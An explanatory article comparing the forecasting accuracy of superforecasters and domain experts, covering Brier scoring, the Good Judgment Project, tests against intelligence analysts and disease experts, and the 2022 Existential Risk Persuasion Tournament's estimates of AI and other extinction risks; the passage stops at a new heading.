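# Superforecasters versus domain experts: who forecasts AI and catastrophe better?

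## Superforecasters, domain experts and how forecasts are scored

A superforecaster is a generalist whom researchers picked for top accuracy on short-run questions, usually about politics and economics. A domain expert is someone with professional knowledge of a question's subject, such as a virologist for a question about an epidemic or a machine-learning researcher for one about AI. Since the 1980s, psychologists have studied parts of the question of who predicts better.

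In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), whose president is the psychologist Philip Tetlock, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 169 participants. The domain experts gave far higher odds of human extinction from AI than the superforecasters did. No one can score those forecasts yet, so anyone deciding which group to believe has to compare their records on other questions, and that comparison is harder than it looks.

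The comparison is difficult partly because the two groups qualify in different ways. Superforecasters qualify by accuracy, originally by finishing in the top 2% of a year's forecasters in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme of the 2010s. FRI also accepts people certified by the company Good Judgment Inc, according to Reynolds in *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*. Experts qualify through their careers. Those on FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a repeated survey about the future of AI, are leading computer scientists, people from the AI industry, economists and policy specialists, and most such people have never had a forecast scored. A typical study therefore compares people who have forecast accurately before with people chosen for their knowledge. If the superforecasters do better, knowledge of the subject may be of little help,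 or the study may have had no way to find the experts who forecast well.

### The Brier score

Most of this research measures accuracy with the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in a 1950 paper on weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (*f* − *x*)², where *f* is the probability the forecaster gave and *x* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Scores are averaged over all the questions, and lower is better. A forecast of 0.9 scores 0.01 if the event happens and 0.81 if it doesn't. Someone who answers 0.5 to everything scores 0.25.

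Under this rule, forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Someone who believes an event is 70% likely and says so can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. If the same person says 90% to look decisive, the expected score worsens to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, the same as for answering 50%.

Averaging people's forecasts also changes the score, and this trips up many comparisons. Suppose three people give 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 to an event that then happens. Their scores are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.01, a mean of about 0.117. Now average the three forecasts before scoring. The result is 0.7, which scores 0.09, although nobody has learned anything new. The same thing happens with any set of forecasts on a yes-or-no question, because

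mean of the individual scores = score of the mean forecast + variance of the forecasts.

The variance here is about 0.027, which equals the gap between the two figures. If the event had not happened, the mean of the individual scores would be about 0.517 and the average forecast would score 0.49, so both would be worse but the gap would be the same. An average forecast can score worse than the best individual, as it does here against the person who said 0.9, but it never scores worse than the individuals do on average. An aggregate forecast, one that combines many people's forecasts, therefore should not be compared with individual forecasts, because the aggregate has an advantage unrelated to skill.

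The scale also varies between studies, so readers need to check which one is used. Some studies, including the main papers on the Good Judgment Project, add up the squared gaps for every possible answer, "no" as well as "yes". On a yes-or-no question this doubles the score, so the scale runs from 0 to 2 and always forecasting 50% scores 0.5.

### What *Expert Political Judgment* tested

Tetlock began collecting forecasts from political experts in the mid-1980s and published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that about 280 economists, political scientists, intelligence analysts and journalists volunteered for the study and made about 28,000 predictions. A review of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and Dan Gardner, gives different figures of 284 experts and 82,361 predictions.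 The second prediction count is about three times the first, probably because experts had to give three probabilities for each question.

In *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, Collins explains that each question offered three outcomes, and the expert divided ten points among them. Economic growth, for example, might fall below 1.75%, land between 1.75% and 3.25%, or exceed 3.25%. The lowest benchmark, a "dart-throwing chimpanzee", gave each outcome a one-third probability. A harder benchmark to beat was simple extrapolation, which always predicted more of the same.

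The average expert did slightly better than random guessing and slightly worse than extrapolation. Specialists had trouble beating experts who were forecasting outside their own field. In Knowledge at Wharton's *Wharton's Philip Tetlock discusses his book, 'Expert Political Judgment'*, Tetlock calls the experts' overconfidence the major finding. Events they were 90% confident about happened about 70% of the time.

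The better experts differed from the worse in their style of thinking, not in their credentials or political ideology. Tetlock borrowed two labels from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin. "Hedgehogs" explain most things by one big idea and readily call an outcome certain or impossible, while "foxes" draw on many partial ideas, hedge, and change their minds. Foxes forecast better than random guessing, and sometimes better than extrapolation, but hedgehogs did worse than random guessing. Collins reports that when events surprised them, foxes revised their beliefs by about 59% of the amount that probability theory prescribed, and hedgehogs by 19%.

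The averaging effect appears here in real data. The average of the hedgehogs' forecasts beat 95% of individual hedgehogs, the average of the foxes' forecasts beat about 70% of individual foxes, and the two averages were similarly accurate. Comparing only the averages would therefore hide the difference between individual foxes and hedgehogs.

The economist Bryan Caplan objected that the test was hard on experts. He argued that Tetlock asked few easy questions, where experts' knowledge would have shown, and that the ready-made answers prevented absurd random guesses, such as that the economy would grow by a million per cent. Berkeley undergraduates, who stood in for unsophisticated forecasters, did far worse than the experts. Collins grants much of this, but replies that experts should be compared with extrapolation, and that they still did poorly by that standard.

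Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* did not test superforecasters. As *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (technicalities, Misha_Yagudin and Arb, 2022) points out, Tetlock compared experts with students and with experts forecasting outside their own subject, and no one had yet identified any skilled amateurs. The book is good evidence that experts forecast politics poorly, but not that any generalists forecast it well.

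Tetlock himself has since pointed out some limits to the case against experts. In *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023) complain that reviewers often exaggerated how badly the experts had done. They also scored some leftover forecasts from 1988 and 1997, which looked 5, 10 and 25 years ahead. Specialists scored 0.034 and the other participants 0.057, on the scale from 0 to 1, when forecasting which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers. Specialists scored 0.097 and the others 0.092 when forecasting which borders would change, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

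The groups were tiny, with 4 proliferation specialists among 13 forecasters in 1988 and 11 among 34 in 1997, and the specialists were identified by their own accounts of their careers. Still, Tetlock and colleagues write in *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* that the study undercuts the common claim that specialists can hardly beat well-informed generalists. Expertise seems to improve forecasts on some subjects but not others, and whether it does so for AI remains an open question.

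### How the Good Judgment Project found superforecasters

Evidence that some generalists forecast well came from a tournament that the US Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA) ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university-based groups competed to give the most accurate probabilities for political and economic events. More than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions (Schoemaker and Tetlock, *Superforecasting*, 2016). One typical question was whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before January 2012. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers chose questions on which a reasonable answer would lie between 10% and 90%.

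The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock led with Barbara Mellers, won the tournament. Mellers, Ungar and colleagues (2014), in *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament*, describe how the project worked in the first two years. Volunteers needed at least a bachelor's degree, and almost two thirds had some postgraduate training, so these generalists were not representative of the public. The researchers assigned them at random to work alone or in teams, with or without training. In about 45 minutes of probability training, volunteers learned to start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened before), average several estimates and watch for overconfidence. Both training and teamwork improved accuracy.

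After the first year the researchers put the top 2%, 60 people, into five elite teams of twelve. Their scores did not fall back towards the average in the second year, as they should have if the 60 had merely been lucky. The second-year Brier scores below use the scale from 0 to 2, and the columns show when in a question's life the forecast was made.

| Forecasters, second year | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
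|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |
| Regular teams with probability training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Individuals without training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |

It is less clear how much of that lead came from personal talent. All 60 joined elite teams, so there was no comparison group of top performers working in ordinary conditions. They also worked much harder, averaging 7.8 forecasts per question against 1.6 in regular teams. According to AI Impacts, about 70% of superforecasters kept their status from one year to the next. Only about 2% would have done so by luck alone, which is strong evidence that something lasting contributed to their performance.

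Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, come closer to isolating lasting differences in skill, because they left the elite teams out of the analysis. They studied 743 forecasters who had answered questions in both years, 199 questions in all. The average score was 0.30 on the scale from 0 to 2, against 0.53 for spreading probability evenly over the possible answers. After the first 25 questions had closed, they picked the 100 best and the 100 worst forecasters and followed them through the rest. The two groups stayed 0.54 of a standard deviation apart for two years. Some of this gap may reflect forecasters' training and teams, since both raised accuracy, but early scores clearly helped predict later ones.

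Political knowledge also predicted accuracy in these data, about as well as intelligence did (test scores for each had a correlation of 0.22 with accuracy). Whether people described themselves as foxes or hedgehogs did not predict accuracy. Good generalists in this tournament knew a fair amount about world politics and also reasoned well with probabilities.

The method has changed little since. Atanasov and Himmelstein (2023) recommend that tournament designers with enough resources start with thousands of forecasters, ask at least 100 questions that resolve within six to nine months, and keep the top 2%. This procedure identifies people who are skilled at forecasting months ahead, but no such tournament has been able to test whether that skill carries over to questions about the year 2100.

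### What makes a comparison fair

For a fair comparison, superforecasters and experts have to answer the same questions, because some questions are easier than others. In the long-range study, someone who knew only the true base rates and always gave them would have scored about 0.08 on nuclear proliferation and 0.13 on borders, so scores on the two topics are hard to compare.

The same problem affects a current comparison between people and AI systems. On FRI's ForecastBench, an index on which 100 is perfect, the typical superforecaster scores 68.9 and the best specialised AI forecasters score 68.8. But as Harford (2026) notes in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, the people answered their questions in 2024 and the AI systems are answering different ones now. The index adjusts for difficulty using a statistical extrapolation that gets less reliable with time.

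Forecasters can also interpret identically worded questions differently. Dan Mayland, a superforecaster whom Reynolds interviewed, was asked whether AI would help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2027. He lowered his forecast to 2% after reading the prize rules, which require a wait of at least two years after publication. A mathematician who had not read the rules might have given a much higher number despite knowing far more about the problems. Mayland also pointed out that forecasters do not all work from the same information. If only one group has seen a crucial document, the scores partly reflect who had access to it.

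The timing of a forecast can affect its score more than the forecaster's skill does. In the table above, the trained regular teams scored 0.16 in a question's last week, much better than the 0.25 superforecasters scored in the first week. A study that takes one forecast from each expert at the start but lets superforecasters update until the end will therefore favor the superforecasters, even if they are no more skilled.

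A fair comparison also requires aggregating both sides' forecasts by the same method, with enough people on each side for the method to work. In some studies, technicalities and colleagues found too few experts to produce a good aggregate. Differing methods also make the well-known contest between the Good Judgment Project and US intelligence analysts harder to interpret.

Last, both groups need the same incentive to be accurate. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers saw their Brier scores throughout and competed for places on leader boards. Tetlock's experts in 1988 and 1997 gave quick, anonymous guesses, and most finished the whole set of proliferation questions in about an hour. Experts may also have an incentive to overestimate the dangers they study, since a specialist gains importance if the danger looks large. Tetlock and colleagues expected to find this bias among the proliferation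 specialists. Everyone overestimated the spread of nuclear weapons, but the specialists did so less than the others.

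## Head-to-head tests on politics and disease

The best-known claim in this debate is that superforecasters beat US intelligence analysts by 30%, even though the analysts had classified information. It first appeared in the Washington Post, in David Ignatius's *More Chatter Than Needed* (2013). Citing an unnamed participant in the project, Ignatius reported that the top outside forecasters had done about 30% better than the average analyst with access to intercepts and other secret data. Christian Ruhl, co-author of a white paper on geopolitical forecasting, wrote in a comment on the review by technicalities and colleagues that someone had leaked the result to Ignatius, that the intelligence agencies never denied it, and that much of the information about the analysts' performance is still classified.

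### Where the 30% figure comes from

People who repeat the claim usually cite an unpublished paper by Goldstein and colleagues (2015). Seth Goldstein managed the IARPA programme that ran the tournament. His team compared the Good Judgment Project's forecasts with the Intelligence Community Prediction Market, where only government analysts could trade. The analysts bet points rather than money, and the market price served as their collective probability.

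The comparison covered 139 questions from autumn 2013 to early summer 2014 and measured error by Brier score, averaged over the days each question was open. The analysts' market scored about 0.23, and the project's best method scored about 0.15. Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler, both of Good Judgment Inc, put the difference at 34.7%. They note that fewer than 20% of the questions had closed when Ignatius published his column, so he cannot have seen the final results. He may have seen the previous year's figures, but they do not know.

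The project's best method, "All Surveys Logit", took the latest forecasts from a selection of volunteers and averaged them, giving more weight to people with better records, more expertise and more favourable psychological test results. It then pushed the weighted average towards 0 or 1, a step called extremizing.

Extremizing can help because forecasters often know different things. If ten people each have a different reason to think an event is 70% likely, someone who knew all ten reasons would probably be more than 70% confident. One common formula replaces the average probability *p* with

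pᵃ / (pᵃ + (1 − p)ᵃ),

where *a* is greater than 1. With *a* = 2, an average of 0.7 becomes about 0.84. If the event happens, the Brier score improves from 0.09 to about 0.02. If it doesn't, the score worsens from 0.49 to about 0.71. Extremizing therefore pays only when the group's average is too cautious.

### Was it a fair contest?

Arb Research, the consultancy that published the review by technicalities and colleagues, objects mainly that the two sides combined their forecasts differently. The Good Judgment Project also ran a prediction market, which did about as well as the analysts' market. In *Can Policymakers Trust Forecasters?* (2023), an article for the Institute for Progress think tank, Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin, who run Arb, later put the like-for-like gap at 10%, which was not statistically significant.

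A simple average of the project's forecasts did notably worse than the analysts' market, but this comparison is also unequal, because a market price is a more sophisticated way to combine forecasts than a simple average.

Separate evidence suggests that the method of aggregation mattered. Dana, Atanasov and colleagues (2019), in *Are markets more accurate than polls?*, had the same people trade on political events and state their probabilities directly. The stated probabilities, once aggregated, were at least as accurate as the market prices. The analysts might have scored better if someone had polled them and applied the project's algorithm, but nobody has tried this.

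Arb also objects that Goldstein's team picked the winning method from about twenty candidates after seeing the results. Doing so usually makes the winner look more accurate than it is. But Goldstein's team replied that several of the project's other methods came within 2% of the same accuracy, so the selection can explain only a little of the gap.

The scoring rule may also have helped the project. Suppose a question asks whether a leader will resign by June. If the leader resigns in the first week, the question closes, and each day's forecast makes up a larger share of the average score than it would if the leader stayed and the question ran until June. Forecasts therefore count for more when the event happens, so a forecaster can gain by reporting a probability that is slightly too high. The project rewarded poll participants by this score, while both markets used a different rule.

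None of this shows how much of the 34.7% came from aggregation. Goldstein and colleagues suggested other explanations, including that the project paid its volunteers and that analysts may trust secret information too much because it is secret. Nobody has measured these effects separately.

It is also unclear what the contest implies about superforecasters or experts. The project's pool mixed thousands of ordinary volunteers with a few dozen superforecasters. A 2017 paper by members of the project nonetheless cited the study as a win for superforecasters, and the first version of Arb's review made the same mistake. Arb reworded the review after a commenter objected, and Good Judgment confirmed a few days later that the study had no superforecaster-only pool.

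Analysts chose which questions to answer, and Ruhl notes that some may have treated the market as a game or a break from their usual work. A specialist on the Horn of Africa, for example, might have been forecasting the price of the rouble. The market's score is therefore a poor guide to how well analysts forecast their own subjects.

### Good Judgment's reply

Urtubey De Césaris and Koehler concede that no data directly compare superforecasters with the analysts' market, so they compare the two indirectly. In the tournament's fourth year, the accuracy of the superforecasters' own prediction market did not differ significantly from that of All Surveys Logit on the same questions. All Surveys Logit had beaten the analysts' market by 34.7% the year before.

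This is some evidence that superforecasters would have beaten the analysts even if both groups had used a market. But it combines results from two different years and sets of questions, and the lack of a significant difference does not prove that the superforecasters' market and the algorithm were equally good. *Crowd Prediction Systems* (2024) supports the argument somewhat, since it found that elite forecasters improve accuracy in both markets and polls, but it did not compare them with experts.

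Warren Hatch of Good Judgment complained more broadly that most of the studies in Arb's review contain no superforecasters. He also rejected the choice between superforecasters and experts, arguing that combining them gives the best results.

### Analysts' reports against an analysts' market

Intelligence analysts mostly write reports, which rarely contain numerical probabilities. Stastny and Lehner (2018), in *Comparative evaluation of the forecast accuracy of analysis reports*, tested whether the forecasts in these reports were as accurate as those from the analysts' prediction market. The agencies' leading specialists on each topic wrote the reports, while the market was open to a broad crowd of analysts. The test did not include superforecasters.

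The researchers turned 99 forecasts from 41 reports into questions for the market. In their invented example, the forecast is that one group's attack on another's militia could lead to widespread fighting. The matching question is whether clashes between the two will kill at least 100 people within a week before a set date. Five experienced analysts, who had not written the reports, read them and estimated the probability that each report implied.

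The market's probabilities missed the outcome by 0.302 on average, and those inferred from the reports missed by 0.416. Traders had newer information, because questions reached the market between 13 and 237 days after the reports came out. That does not seem to explain the market's lead, because the lead shrank as the delay grew, from 0.170 for the shortest delays to 0.017 for delays of more than 50 days.

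The reports were also hard to interpret. On 22 of the 83 questions that at least two readers answered, the readers' estimates differed by 50 percentage points or more.

Mandel (2019), in *Too soon to tell*, objected that the readers may have substituted their own opinions for what the reports implied. They had given their personal forecasts just before reading, and these had a correlation of 0.52 with the probabilities they then drew from the reports. His reanalysis used Brier scores:

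| Forecast | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Analysts' market | 0.188 |
| Readers' own forecasts, before reading | 0.194 |
| Probabilities inferred from the reports | 0.252 |
| Readers' own forecasts, after reading | 0.150 |

The readers matched the market even though they worked alone. After reading the reports, they scored better than the market, though that lead could be due to chance.

In *A response to Mandel's (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*, Lehner and Stastny (2019) answered that some correlation is inevitable because both sets of forecasts are about the same events. Someone who guesses Toronto's monthly temperatures and then copies a weather site's figures will produce two similar lists without any bias. To measure the bias, they compared each reader's inferred probabilities with the other readers' personal forecasts. The average correlation was 0.43 when both sets came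 from the same reader and 0.26 when they came from different readers. The difference between the squares of these figures suggests that bias accounts for only about 12% of the variation. They added that they were judging the reports as readers understood them, not as the authors meant them.

Their reply largely answers the charge of bias, but it doesn't refute Mandel's other finding, that individual analysts could match the market. If that finding is right, the reports' poor showing may come more from vague writing than from specialists' poor judgment. Readers also seem to have learned from the specialists' analysis even when they rejected its conclusion. In 37 cases, readers moved their own forecast away from what the report implied, and in 32 of them the forecast improved.

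### Forecasts of disease

Disease outbreaks are the subject closest to global catastrophe on which many forecasts have resolved. The most useful test is a tournament that the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security ran with the forecasting company Hypermind from January 2019 to March 2020. Sell, Warmbrod and colleagues (2021) report in *Using prediction polling to harness collective intelligence for disease forecasting* that 562 volunteers answered 61 questions about 19 diseases, including Ebola, influenza and, near the end, COVID-19. Public-health professionals made up 54% of the volunteers, and 15% had other health-related backgrounds.

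The tournament also included 132 skilled forecasters whom Hypermind had vetted through years of trading on political and business questions. They resemble superforecasters but did not qualify in the same way. Only 11 of them reported a health-related background.

Vetted forecasters made up only 23% of participants but five of the top ten. Seven of the top ten had a health-related background, about the same share as among all participants (69%). The winner was both a public-health professional and a vetted forecaster. Ten people are too few to support strong conclusions, and points accumulated daily, so the rankings depended on participation as well as accuracy.

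An unpublished extension of the study compared the two groups as crowds. Technicalities and colleagues found no other study that did this, and they report that the forecasters did about 3% better. According to IFP, experts who also had forecasting experience did best of all. If IFP means the vetted forecasters with health backgrounds, that group had at most 11 people. Leech and Yagudin warn that the result may understate forecasters' usual advantage, because these experts had all volunteered to forecast and may be better at it than most of their colleagues.

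The tournament also shows how much aggregation can improve accuracy without changing the forecasters. On 54 of the questions, the average participant scored 0.466, almost the same as chance. A simple average of everyone's forecasts scored 0.331. Keeping only the most recent 30% of forecasts lowered this to 0.276, and Hypermind's full algorithm, which also used track records and extremizing, reached 0.245, which no individual beat. The full algorithm's error was 26% lower than that of the simple average of the same people's forecasts, not far below the famous 30%.

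### Experts and laypeople on COVID-19

Most studies of COVID-19 forecasts compared experts with a benchmark other than generalists, or with none. *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic* (McAndrew and Reich, 2022) surveyed specialists in disease modelling 13 times from February to May 2020 and averaged their predictions with equal weights. The experts predicted confirmed cases accurately a week ahead and gave an early warning of how severe the pandemic would be. The study did not compare them with generalists.

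McAndrew also worked on *Aggregating human judgment probabilistic predictions of COVID-19 transmission, burden, and preventative measures* (Codi, Luk and colleagues, 2022), with co-authors from Good Judgment Inc and the public forecasting site Metaculus. They found that combined human forecasts often beat computational models, but this is little evidence on whether generalists beat experts. IFP reports that Metaculus users beat a panel of experts at predicting US cases and deaths, though most Metaculus users are not superforecasters.

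Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, did compare experts with laypeople. In April 2020 they asked 140 British experts and 2,086 laypeople to make four predictions about the pandemic by the end of the year. The experts, recruited through social media, were mainly statisticians, mathematical modellers and clinicians, with 19 epidemiologists among them. This study also had no superforecaster group.

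The median expert predicted 30,000 British deaths and the median layperson 20,000. The official count was 75,346. For each of the four questions, participants also gave a range that they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true value, so a well-calibrated person's ranges would have contained it on three. The experts averaged 1.8 and the laypeople 0.5. Even laypeople in the top quarter on a numeracy test averaged only 0.7, so the experts' advantage probably wasn't just due to being good with numbers. The true values for three of the questions were estimates, but the experts also did better on the death count, which was not an estimate.

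This is good evidence that relevant knowledge helps, though beating the public is much easier than beating superforecasters. The experts also badly underestimated the disaster. Forecasts for the 2014 Ebola outbreak, however, were often too high. Recchia and colleagues cite a review of seven published "best case" forecasts, four of which still predicted more deaths than occurred. Disease experts therefore do not seem to consistently overestimate how bad an outbreak will be.

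Newer work has mostly compared people with models. *Human judgement forecasting of COVID-19 in the UK* collected weekly forecasts from a crowd in the summer of 2021, and the combined forecasts were about as accurate as those of a European group of models. *Forecasting the spatial spread of an Ebola epidemic in real time*, a 2025 study, also compares experts with mathematical models. In the earlier COVID-19 studies it reviews, people tended to beat individual models on cases but did worse than combined models on deaths. Self-declared experts alone showed the same pattern.

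That leaves two estimates of the gap between generalists and experts in which both groups' forecasts were aggregated in similar ways. The gap was 10% on political questions, which may be due to chance, and 3% on disease questions. On a score of 0.245, a 3% difference is less than 0.01, while changing the aggregation method in the Hypermind tournament changed the score by 0.086. Neither group of generalists was made up only of superforecasters, and most of the questions resolved within months.

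## The 2022 tournament on extinction risk and the attempts to explain its result

Unlike the tests on politics and disease, the XPT compared domain experts with superforecasters themselves, and it asked about dates as distant as 2100. Tetlock and the economist Ezra Karger, now FRI's research director, began planning it in 2021. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord had recently published his personal estimates of the risks to humanity in *The Precipice*. Many people cited his figures, but nobody had put the same carefully defined questions to a large group.

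### Who took part and what they did

Of the 169 participants, 89 were superforecasters and 80 were experts. FRI's page and Williams's post on the tournament's biological risks both give these numbers, but *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reverses them. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris (2024), in *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that about 500 people applied to take part. FRI's staff then used applicants' publications and work history to judge who counted as an expert. The experts came from universities, industry and think tanks. More of them worked on AI than on climate change, and only about ten were nuclear specialists.

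The tournament had four stages. Participants first forecast alone. Superforecasters and experts then discussed the questions in separate teams and could update their forecasts. In the third stage, FRI merged the superforecaster teams with the expert teams, and the combined teams argued and updated again. Finally, the teams read one another's forecasts and could revise their own. Participants explained their reasoning throughout and wrote about five million words.

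Every participant had to answer the questions about catastrophe (the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years) and extinction (the human population falling below 5,000). Each also received a random selection of 45 shorter-run questions. In *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), the economist Matt Clancy reports that participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament.

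FRI paid participants for both persuasion and accuracy. Teammates voted on whose comments and explanations were most useful, and the winners received cash prizes. FRI also set money aside for bonuses in 2024 and 2030 for the people whose short-run forecasts proved most accurate.

### The forecasts for 2100

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gave the headline results in July 2023. The table shows each group's median forecast at the end of the tournament. In some rows "experts" means everyone in the expert group, and in others it means only the specialists on that risk, as the second column shows.

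| Event by 2100 | Which experts | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | All | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | All | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe from AI | AI experts | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction from AI | AI experts | 3% | 0.38% |
| Extinction from nuclear war | Nuclear experts | 0.55% | 0.074% |

People sometimes quote the 6% and 1% as forecasts about AI, but they cover every cause of extinction.

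The two groups' forecasts can look close or far apart depending on whether one compares them by difference or by ratio. On nuclear extinction they differ by less than half a percentage point, but the experts' figure is about seven times the superforecasters'. The ratio matters more to someone who multiplies the probability by the harm the disaster would do, while the difference matters more to someone who wants to keep the total risk below a limit such as 5%.

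Superforecasters put the chance of a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 at 4%, almost twice their figure for an AI catastrophe. But they thought AI was about five times as likely as nuclear war to cause extinction. They put the chance of extinction from engineered pathogens at 0.01%. FRI asked about engineered pathogens in a separate survey after the tournament because its funders worried that discussing the question might spread dangerous information.

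The two groups gave almost the same probability of extinction from natural causes, such as asteroids, at about 0.004%. This is evidence against the idea that the experts exaggerate every danger. The groups also agreed more about AI's progress than about its risks. FRI defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities, and the median expert expected one by 2046, while the median superforecaster expected one by 2060. But AI experts gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 15% in a year before 2100, and superforecasters gave 2% to 3%. Much of the disagreement was therefore about what advanced AI would do to the world once it existed.

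### Scoring forecasts about 2100

Bonuses for accuracy cannot motivate forecasters on a question about 2100, especially one about extinction. FRI therefore rewarded intersubjective accuracy, which is how well a person predicts the other participants' forecasts. An earlier paper, *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, had proposed this method under the name "reciprocal scoring".

On each long-run question, participants gave their own probability and predicted both what superforecasters would say and what experts would say. FRI rewarded the two predictions according to how close they came to the groups' actual forecasts. It did not reward participants' own probabilities, although most of the published results, including those in the table, use them.

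The method relies on forecasters expecting superforecasters to examine the evidence carefully and reach a sensible answer. In that case, the best way to predict the superforecasters' answer is to examine the same evidence carefully. But if a forecaster expects them to be biased, the best prediction will include the bias.

Karger and his co-authors tested the method on short-run questions with 1,500 members of the public. They gave 500 people no reward for accuracy, rewarded another 500 for accuracy, and rewarded the rest for predicting what superforecasters would say. The last two groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the first. So the method can get people to think harder about questions that resolve soon.

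Scoring participants on how well they predict each group's forecasts cannot show which group is right about 2100. A participant who predicted that superforecasters would put the risk of extinction from AI at 0.38% and that AI experts would put it at 3% would earn a perfect score even if both estimates were far too high or far too low.

This limits what one can conclude from a result that seems to favour the superforecasters. Participants with higher intersubjective accuracy gave lower probabilities of catastrophe and extinction from every source. Among superforecasters, the top fifth on this measure put the probability of extinction from AI at 0.088%, less than a quarter of the figure for all superforecasters. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, but only because they were better at predicting other superforecasters' forecasts; the two groups predicted experts' forecasts about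 equally well. Superforecasters are a fairly small community whose members often discuss forecasts, so their advantage may come from knowing their colleagues' opinions.

### Four months of argument

The discussions changed few minds. The AI experts' median forecast for extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap shrank from 5.5 percentage points to about 2.6, but the experts' median was still about eight times the superforecasters'.

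Even that movement may not have come from persuasion. The change was statistically significant if each forecast counts as independent, but the participants had spent months talking to one another. News about AI may also have affected them. And 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the group of experts changed between the first and final forecasts. Karger considers the dropout a serious problem for measuring changes of mind, but not for the final medians, because he thinks those who left would have changed their forecasts as little as those who stayed.

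Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no result could show them to be wrong. The researchers point out that the people most convinced of AI risk gave extreme forecasts for distant dates but not for near ones, and overestimated how much risk others would predict. But someone who expects AI to become dangerous only when it far exceeds human ability would also give extreme forecasts only for distant dates. It is harder to explain the overestimates of others' forecasts this way.

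The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) is one of the public reviews of FRI's original report. The Unjournal later commented that its evaluators had wanted more statistical measures and tests, and that the journal version did not add them. It used the AI model Claude to compare the versions and invited the authors to respond. More tests could have shown how far the medians might shift with a different sample of experts, though they would not have settled who was right about 2100.

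### Why the experts saw more danger

Some of the gap may reflect who becomes an expert. People who fear AI have more reason to study its dangers than people who think the fear is silly. The effective altruism movement gives much of its attention to extinction risk, and about 42% of the XPT's experts had attended one of its meetups, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Karger concedes that FRI used a convenience sample and that its experts may have been younger than most, but he says their estimates resemble those in earlier surveys of experts. That is only partly reassuring, since those surveys could have attracted the same sort of people.

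Selection may also have narrowed the gap. Three superforecasters told Karger they would not take part because they thought the experts were simply wrong. Some of the most worried experts may have preferred to spend the time reducing the risks.

It is also unclear whether the experts' interest in AI safety counts against them. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of AI experts, found that those who knew least about the main ideas in AI safety were also the least worried about catastrophe. The arguments may convince people who study them, or worried people may be more likely to study them, and the survey fits both explanations.

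Participants who estimated higher risks from AI also tended to estimate higher risks from nuclear war and disease. Some may be more pessimistic by temperament. Karger points out that someone might also reasonably think the world is fragile in general, or that AI will make pandemics and nuclear war more likely. He sees no way to tell these explanations apart with the tournament's data.

#### Base rates and new technologies

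Superforecasters usually start from a base rate, and their agreement with the experts about asteroids shows how well this works when millions of years of evidence exist. There is no comparable record for machines more capable than people, so a forecast depends largely on which base rate the forecaster chooses. A forecaster could start from the fact that no new technology has wiped out humanity, or from the fact that other large mammals often went extinct after humans arrived.

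The sceptics noted that humanity has always survived. Their teams also argued that killing all but 5,000 people would be extraordinarily difficult, since millions live in remote places and an AI would have little reason to hunt them down. They added that AI researchers had made bold predictions before and been wrong. One superforecaster who took the risk seriously wrote afterwards that many colleagues saw the latest progress as more hype, and that he could not get them to look at it closely enough to understand why he disagreed.

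Doubts about AI's progress explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, participants were asked to assume that by 2070 cheap AI systems could fully replace human labour, or had transformed the world as profoundly. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, while the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, still six times as high. (The starting figures differ from those in the table because not everyone answered the survey.)

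#### Skill over short horizons

Nobody knows whether the superforecasters' short-run skill extends to forecasts about AI in 2100, but the experts have no track record that far ahead either. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found the two groups about equally accurate overall on 38 of the tournament's short-run questions.

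Skilled forecasters also disagree among themselves. Samotsvety, a group of forecasters with a strong record, estimated a much higher risk from AI than the XPT's superforecasters did. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* discusses which to trust. Samotsvety's members may have spent longer on the question and may know more about the technology, though both are guesses. The XPT had far more forecasters, 88 against 13, and rewarded them for intersubjective accuracy. The two forecasts also used different definitions, and Samotsvety's assumed that no other catastrophe would come first, so it is hard to tell exactly how much they disagree.

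Samotsvety's forecast still counts against the claim that good forecasters in general think the risk is tiny. It is weaker evidence that the risk is high, because members of a small group can influence one another and may have joined with similar views.

#### Stating tiny probabilities

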